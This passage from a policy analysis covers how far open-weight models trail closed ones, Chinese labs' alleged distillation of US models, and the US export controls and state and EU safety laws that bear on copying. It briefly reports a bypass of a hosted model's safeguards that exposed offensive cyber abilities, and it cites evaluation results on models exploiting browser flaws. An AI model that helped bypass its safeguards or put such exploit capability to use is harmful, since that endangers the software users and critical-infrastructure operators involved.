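D is the open model's release date, and T is the date a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The formula ignores the six-point difference between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, a closed model released in March that scores 157.7.

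The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which GPT-5 had passed eight months earlier, to 159.3, which is above GPT-5.4 Pro's score. Errors probably push many models' scores in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests. Even so, a change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

The choice of test matters more. Several groups measured GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

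| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects combined | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
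| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI found an even wider spread for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The model was about two months behind US models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests weren't public.

To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

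p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

Most of that difference came from a few tests. The two models were within four points of each other on three sets of competition mathematics. But DeepSeek's model solved 32% of difficult cyber challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* also found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It notes that private tests can overstate the gap if an outside company hosts the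 open model poorly. To rule this out, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of the developer's published scores.

A trend line fitted to many models avoids relying on a single release. But scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the result then depends on the type of line, and that the line can hide a sudden change.

### What the lag means for custody of weights

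AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

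This delay matters to a government that keeps weights closed to slow the spread of an ability, regardless of how the open model's developer caught up. But the average can be misleading for a specific danger. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank, gives Kimi K3 an ECI of 158 and Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 163. K3 was much further behind in attacking software. UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

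A model can also be dangerous while it trails the leading models. In the same exercise, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By late October, Epoch AI had reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

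Gaps measured in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind its US rivals in October, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 and 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a difference of 28%. The two comparisons used different models and different tests, and scores bunch together on a test that most leading models nearly complete.

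### Why the lag doesn't isolate distillation

Distillation's contribution to catching up is the difference between two lags:

months gained = lag without distillation − observed lag

Researchers can measure the current gap between closed and open-weight models, but not how large it would be without extraction. A company that is six months behind might have been seven months behind, or eighteen, if it had not trained on the answers of a rival's model.

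SCSP's chart, which uses approximate values from Epoch AI's data, shows the US lead over China falling from 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although US agencies allege that more Chinese companies were extracting answers by then. Extraction may have contributed little, or the lead might have grown more without it. SCSP describes the extraction campaigns as a serious threat but cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

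Comparing the accused companies doesn't settle the question either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that Anthropic attributed the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers. Anthropic attributed about 23 times as many to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 ECI points above DeepSeek-V3.2 and came out almost two months later. But the counts cover only one provider, and some of the exchanges may have come too late to affect either model.

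Epoch AI groups the other ways companies can catch up into inventing better methods and reproducing other developers' methods. DeepSeek has done the first by developing techniques that reduce the computation its models need. As an example of the second, Epoch AI says a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. That is about as long as the current lag in cyber skills.

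Talent and computing power also affect the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them now stay there. Epoch AI thinks US companies probably still have the best researchers, partly because they pay much more. It also suspects that the capability gap has stayed fairly stable because the gap in computing power has stayed stable too. If so, a steady lag would be unsurprising even without anyone distilling a rival's model.

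Developers also choose what to train for, and a company may prefer a cheap model to the most capable one. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. Training priorities could also explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links to distillation. Distillation is a plausible explanation too, because the public versions of US models have safeguards that block many requests for help with attacks.

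### The missing experiment

Outsiders cannot run the direct test, which is to train the same model with and without the disputed answers. According to CNAS, they lack the Chinese developer's baseline model, its private training data and the extracted answers, which are scattered across several US providers. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and CNAS cites a projection of over $1 billion by 2027.

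The result would also depend on what replaced the disputed answers. If nothing did, it would show the value of having any such data. Replacing them with answers from an open-weight model would instead show the value of having copied a closed one, which matters more for access controls. This second effect could be much smaller. Lambert argues that strong open-weight models increasingly remove the need for Claude or GPT as teachers and may be easier to distil.

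Anthropic could answer part of the question without paying for pre-training again. It could fine-tune one of DeepSeek's published base models on the exchanges it attributed to the three companies, many of which it presumably still holds, and compare the result with a copy fine-tuned on other data. This would show what the answers can add to a capable model, though not how the accused companies used them. Customer privacy might limit what Anthropic could use, and none of the accusers appears to have published such a test.

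Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models could help as much. CNAS also calls for more controlled experiments, but argues that the government shouldn't wait for complete evidence before acting.

### Estimates of distillation's share

Epoch AI starts from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A technique helps the smaller companies catch up only if it benefits them more than their larger rivals. New methods spread in both directions, and large companies can copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models. Distilling a leading model mainly helps those behind, which is why it considers distillation the most promising of the three routes. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap in computing power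 severalfold but doesn't close a tenfold one.

A saving in computation can be converted into time. If, for illustration, the computation needed to match the best models rises tenfold each year, a threefold saving is equivalent to 12 × log₁₀(3), or about 5.7 months, and a 1.5-fold saving to about 2.1 months. Under this assumption, plausible guesses about how much computation distillation saves give benefits ranging from minor to as long as the whole observed lag.

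Lambert's view implies a figure towards the lower end for the strongest models. He thinks these models add little as graders and mainly help a developer get started in a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which US models are far ahead. But he says finding good prompts is often the hardest part today, and a teacher's answers don't solve that problem. He thinks the grading requests Anthropic reported were too few to have had much effect, and suspects they were used to start an internal model or a small experiment.

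CNAS's inference from the companies' willingness to pay, discussed earlier, depends on how much they paid. The highest estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns is 400 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million at an assumed $10 per million tokens. A company facing training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars could reasonably spend that much on a small improvement. Fraudulent accounts and staff time would raise the total, while shared subscriptions would lower it.

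Lambert argues from direct experience of training models, and Epoch AI from measurements of smaller models. Both are better evidence of the size of the effect than the companies' willingness to pay, but neither is enough to estimate the effect in months for a model like Kimi K3.

### The argument over chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China so that Chinese developers have less computing power. CNAS argues that distillation helps them get around the restrictions, because US data centres generate the training data and leave the developers' own chips free for other work. But Anthropic said in its February 2026 post that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, and that restricting chips therefore limits both independent training and distillation.

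The table divides the computation by who supplies it, which makes the two claims easier to judge. It uses the same 400 billion tokens and the earlier approximations of 2 × N × D for generating text and 6 × N × D for training on it. The calculations assume a teacher with 100 billion active parameters and a student with 32 billion, like Kimi K2.5. The teacher's size is an assumption because the providers don't publish it. The final row is Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5.

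| Work | Whose chips | Operations | Share of Kimi K2.5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | The provider's | 8.0 × 10²² | 1.4% |
| Training the student on them once | The copyist's | 7.7 × 10²² | 1.3% |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | The developer's | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Collecting the answers takes the copyist hardly any computing power. Training on them would take one chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second about 2,200 days, so a thousand such chips could finish in just over two days. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to prevent extraction or the fine-tuning that follows. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for the rest of the work, because the copyist still needs a capable base model, reinforcement learning and enough computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training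 runs.

The table also suggests that the chip savings CNAS describes are small if they come only from not having to generate answers. Distillation could save far more by making some experiments and reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the teacher's developer already knows what works. If that reduces the computing power needed by a factor of three, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power can perform like one with about a third of it. Chip controls would then hold the company back less than intended, but the number of chips it has would still limit what it could build.

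Bloomberg Intelligence sees DeepSeek's progress as a reason to doubt the controls, while 80,000 Hours emphasises that China's AI industry still depends on American chips. A six-month lag is compatible with both views, because neither side can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if their access to chips were unrestricted, or if they had no access to US models.

Restrictions on chips and on distillation both tightened in late 2026, so their effects are harder to separate than if only one had changed. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with hidden chains of thought. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap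 could grow to nine months. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington recommending stricter chip controls and anti-distillation measures as a single package. If the government adopts both and the gap widens, the wider gap alone won't show which measure caused it.

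## Export controls on weights and on access

Chip controls limit what a copyist can train, but they don't stop anyone from querying the original model. The US government has tried two other kinds of export control that affect copying more directly. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of advanced models but not hosted use. A June 2026 order covered the use of two hosted models and lasted 18 days. Neither was aimed at extraction, but they would affect a copyist very differently.

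### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes an item, often with a technical threshold. An exporter compares its product with the entries, then checks whether it needs a licence for the destination, the recipient or the intended use. If so, it applies to BIS, which often starts from a presumption of approval or of denial. For some transactions, an exporter that meets certain conditions can use a licence exception instead of applying.

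Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a company in California shows a controlled file to a French engineer, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. The export rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

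These definitions suit weights fairly well, because a person either has the file or doesn't. They are harder to apply to a hosted model, because the customer receives only text.

### The 2025 control on weights

In its 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered all the learned parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counted towards that total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

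BIS used computation as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, but the rule treated recipients very differently.

| Recipient of the weights | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
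|---|---|
| A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 listed allies, operating anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China | No application needed if the recipient met security conditions |
| Foreign employees of such a company | No licence needed for deemed exports |
| The London subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed, because the exception depended on the parent's headquarters |
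| A company based in any other country | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Anyone, if the developer had already published the weights | No licence needed |

The rule also applied to models trained abroad. If a foreign developer trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US export rules, the weights became subject to those rules too.

The controls exempted open weights, so developers could publish weights and export published ones freely. They could also train a published model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open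 models outweighed their risks for the moment.

BIS did not restrict API access because it wanted people around the world to be able to use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also noted that hosted models have safeguards to block help with weapons, and that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

### What the weights rule meant for a copy

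BIS explicitly reasoned that countries of concern couldn't train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips, so controlling the finished weights would keep the models' abilities from them. Distilling a model also takes chips, but probably fewer than training one from scratch.

The definition of the controlled item depended on the amount of training computation and on whether the weights were public. The source of the training text didn't matter, so the same threshold applied to a student model trained on another model's answers as to any other model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the threshold amount.

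Distillation also makes computation a poorer guide to capability. Suppose one US company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model, and a second nearly matches its performance with 5 × 10²⁵ operations by training on the closed model's answers. Only the first company would have needed a licence to export its model's weights.

A company could stay even further from the threshold by starting from a published model. Fine-tuning a student on 400 billion tokens, as in the earlier estimate, would use about 1/260 of the additional training the rule allowed.

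Because the rule exempted models weaker than the best open one, successful copying could have narrowed the control as well as bypassed it. If a copyist had published a student model as capable as a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less than that would also have become exempt. BIS's reasoning would still have held, because restricting an ability that anyone can download achieves little.

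BIS never enforced the rule, so none of this happened in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's client note *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new BIS rule formally rescinded it and removed ECCN 4E091, along with the provision on models trained abroad.

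### Why remote use was not an export

BIS had already considered whether using software remotely counts as an export, in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud services, where customers rent computing power or run software on a provider's computers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, these opinions established that remote access to software is not an export, or a deemed export, unless the provider also transfers technology or source code.

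A provider that sells computing power doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user, so there is nothing for export law to control. Cloud companies have relied on this reasoning for nearly two decades.

On this view, a US company could answer 16 million queries from a foreign laboratory without exporting its model, because the weights would never leave its servers. This follows from the opinions' assumption that using software does not give the customer a copy of it. That assumption was sound for most cloud services in 2009, but it is weaker for a language model, because a customer who uses the model enough can collect the training data for another model that does much of the same work.

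The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it as of 17 November. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

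The bill's supporters are mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they can't buy. The bill would let BIS control hosted models but wouldn't itself require a licence for any particular chatbot, so BIS would still have to decide which models to control and for whom.

Critics worry that this power is too broad. Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, proposes that licensing should depend on how much lasting capability a transaction transfers, with a transfer of weights at one end of the scale and ordinary use of a monitored service at the other. The principle is sensible, but extraction is hard to place on that scale because each query looks like ordinary use, and the lasting transfer appears only when someone considers millions of queries together.

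### The order of June 2026

The Commerce Department acted on hosted models before Congress had settled the question. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to let any foreign person use them. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

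Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a more limited group with some of those safeguards lifted.

The reported trigger was a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says a US company had told senior officials that researchers could do this. The bypass reportedly gave users the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given the company a detailed written justification for the government's position.

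The reported concern was therefore that foreigners might misuse the hosted model rather than distil it. In 2025, BIS had cited such safeguards as one reason hosted access was safer than giving away weights. A year later, doubts about those safeguards led the Commerce Department to restrict hosted access too.

On the day it received the letter, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in the world, including Americans, whose use the order didn't restrict. It had no other way to comply because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026).

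On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

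### The legal arguments

Lutnick claimed two legal bases for his first letter, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

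Officials call a notice of this kind an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. They usually concern particular Chinese customers, and the government doesn't publish them. Just Security found the breadth of this order unprecedented.

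Mayer Brown objects that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm argues that US law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. It adds that the letter treated API access as a release of technology, contrary to the three advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website.

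The pending Remote Access Security Act adds to that objection, since Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had. This argument has limited force by itself, because legislators sometimes confirm existing powers to remove doubt. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change, which strengthens the argument.

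The second legal basis, section 744.22(b), concerns military-intelligence services in named countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the model's offensive abilities gave BIS factual grounds for concern about those services. It is much harder to see how that concern justified requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, filed the first lawsuit against the government over the order on 23 June. It had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Its complaint in Legion LegalTech v. United States argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform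 Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

The court never ruled on these arguments because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims. Sawicki (2026) reported this on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, days after news that the embargo had been lifted. It therefore remains unsettled whether answering a foreigner's query can legally be an export. The Commerce Department could send another such letter, and its recipient would face the same uncertainty.

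Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead set technical criteria for the models that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, though BIS would still have to establish that it can regulate remote use.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to remote access to chips, but not remote access to models. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule removed ECCN 4E091.

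The new control concerns data centres outside the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. If a data centre starts providing that much to these companies after receiving the chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which also needs authorisation.

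That approach keeps the control attached to a physical item, but WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule. The law firm also thinks the rule may cover indirect use, so a supplier might need a licence if it knows that a permitted customer of the data centre will train or provide AI models for a restricted company.

Even on that reading, the rule would probably not apply to an extraction campaign. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. At 16 bits, the limit corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Generating 400 billion tokens with the hypothetical teacher used earlier takes 8.0 × 10²² operations. Doing this in 30 days, on chips that achieve a tenth of their maximum speed, would require about 5 million units,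 less than half the limit.

A copyist could also fine-tune the student on rented chips without crossing the limit. Chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would complete one training pass over those 400 billion tokens in about three days. The rule is a much greater obstacle to pre-training a large base model.

### One laboratory under different rules

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in China wants to train a student model on the answers of a closed US model. The laboratory has a subsidiary in Singapore and owns a company in Delaware that employs only US citizens. A Canadian developer with no connection to the laboratory also uses the US model. The table shows who could query the US model without a licence under each design, assuming that everyone gives their true identity.

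| Design of the rule | Laboratory in China | Singapore subsidiary | Delaware company | Canadian developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, as in the 2025 rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access, judged by the customer's location | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access, judged by the ultimate parent's headquarters | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Access, judged by nationality, as in the June 2026 order | No | No | Probably | No |

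A rule that covers only weights stops the laboratory from obtaining the original file but lets it query the model from its own offices. The rule also wouldn't cover the student model trained to copy the original if the student fell below the threshold or the laboratory published it.

Judging customers by location blocks the most direct route with modest effort, since providers can check billing addresses and network locations. But the laboratory can still send its queries through a subsidiary in Singapore. A rule based on the ultimate parent covers that subsidiary, but the provider has to find out who owns each business customer, sometimes through several layers of holding companies. It must also decide how to treat joint ventures and partial ownership.

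The Delaware company is the hardest case because export law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as American, whoever owns it, and a US provider that serves American staff in the United States isn't exporting anything in the usual sense. The same difficulty arises with physical goods. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes an August 2026 bill in Congress, the ADVERSARIES Act, that would make BIS review whether US affiliates of blacklisted companies can obtain products their foreign parents can't.

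The June order had the opposite fault for this purpose, because it shut out the Canadian, who posed no threat of copying, but could have let the Delaware company continue. It was also stricter about foreign employees than the 2025 rule, which would have let Anthropic's foreign engineers work with the weights themselves. The June order initially barred those engineers from querying the models.

Identifying who rents computing power is far more practical than identifying who sends queries. The November rule calls for chip suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries, and treats it as a warning sign if the data centre doesn't provide enough information. Few customers rent thousands of chips, so checking them is feasible, but a popular AI service may have millions of users, many of whom reach it through another company's software. Greenberg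 Traurig warned companies that their own internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

A provider could limit ownership checks to heavy users, as the November rule does with its computing threshold. But the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 700 exchanges per account, so a threshold of 10,000 exchanges would miss a typical account. The threshold would have to apply to an operator's total use across accounts, and providers already face the problem of detecting which accounts belong to the same operator.

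Real copyists also lie about who they are. Anthropic's ban on customers in China didn't prevent the campaigns the company reported, and a legal ban would not by itself have revealed the fraudulent accounts. A law could still help by exposing resellers to penalties and giving providers a stronger reason to verify customers, which they may otherwise neglect because it reduces sales. Congress is also considering measures against the copyists themselves, including H.R. 8283 and sanctions.

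Even if an access rule were perfectly enforced, the laboratory could still train on an open-weight model's outputs, on AI-written text from public web pages, and on anything it had collected before the rule took effect. The rule would do the most to slow the copying of abilities that only the newest closed models have, provided it applied from the day of release.

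## Safety laws, licences and weight security

Export rules limit who can receive a model's weights or use the model. Safety laws require developers to assess and disclose the dangers of their most powerful models, which the laws mostly identify by how much computation was used to train them. These laws, like the 2025 export rule, may therefore cover a teacher model but miss a student model trained on its answers. New York's original AI safety law had a clause to prevent this, but legislators deleted it in 2026.

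### New York's deleted clause on distillation

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

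The bill defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition applied however the developer obtained the output, so it covered both a company shrinking its own model and a copyist using fraudulent accounts. It didn't cover training a model as large as the original. It probably also didn't cover developers that used the larger model only to grade the smaller one's attempts in reinforcement learning, which isn't supervised learning.

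A bigger weakness was that the bill imposed duties only on "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A new company that spent $7 million training a student model on a closed model's answers would have had a frontier model, but no duties until it had trained about 15 of them. The clause would therefore mostly have affected established developers.

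Two other parts of the bill were relevant to copying. A large developer had to describe how it tested whether its model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It also had to report unauthorised use of a frontier model within 72 hours if this was evidence of an increased risk of such harm. A developer that found thousands of fraudulent accounts collecting answers about cyberattacks might have had to report them.

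Hochul had signed the Act on the condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole original article, which also removed the testing requirement and the duty to report unauthorised use.

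The new definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027. As of mid-November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) lists no further changes.

### What California and New York cover now

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York now uses the same definition. Neither state's definition mentions distillation or the source of the training text.

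The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a copyist starts from an open-weight model, the total therefore seems to include the computation used to train that base model, but not the computation used to train the teacher. However, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power itself. A company that lightly fine-tunes a very large base model might therefore own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The wording is ambiguous, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune such models to check whether the law applies to them.

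All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

Extraction isn't on either state's list of critical safety incidents. The closest entry covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this entry, a developer wouldn't have to report a theft of weights until it led to an injury or death. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

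The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap, because it concerns incidents in which a frontier model does something such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. On a literal reading, the teacher's developer doesn't have to assess the same harm from a student model below the threshold.

The two state laws are stricter than the 2025 export rule in one respect. The export rule would have stopped controlling closed models less capable than the best open one. The state laws exclude dangerous information that is already public, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so an open-weight copy that provides the same information doesn't reduce the original developer's duties.

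California's legislators expected to revise the definitions. They acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

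A distillation clause would be hard for outsiders to verify. They can sometimes estimate how much computation a model's training used from the company's chips and the model's size, but the source of the training text appears mainly in the developer's own records. Tests to identify a distilled model from its outputs have so far been unreliable.

### How the EU counts a teacher's answers

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models basic duties and adds stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission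 bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

Unlike the state laws, the guidelines explicitly cover synthetic data. Developers must count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that isn't public, including answers they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Developers need not count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" or the computation used to generate public synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

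The guidelines therefore count the computation a teacher uses to generate text but leave out the much larger amount used to train it. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would have to generate about 500 trillion tokens to use as much computation as a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

One good reason to leave out the teacher's training is that including it would put even very weak students in the strictest category. The smallest student of DeepSeek's R1 scored only a little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, but it would count as a systemic risk if its teacher had used enough computation.

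A company that distils its own model may face stricter treatment than an outsider who copies it. The Commission regards later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes models hard to separate. A provider's own distilled version might therefore inherit the original's duties, while a rival's copy would be a separate model.

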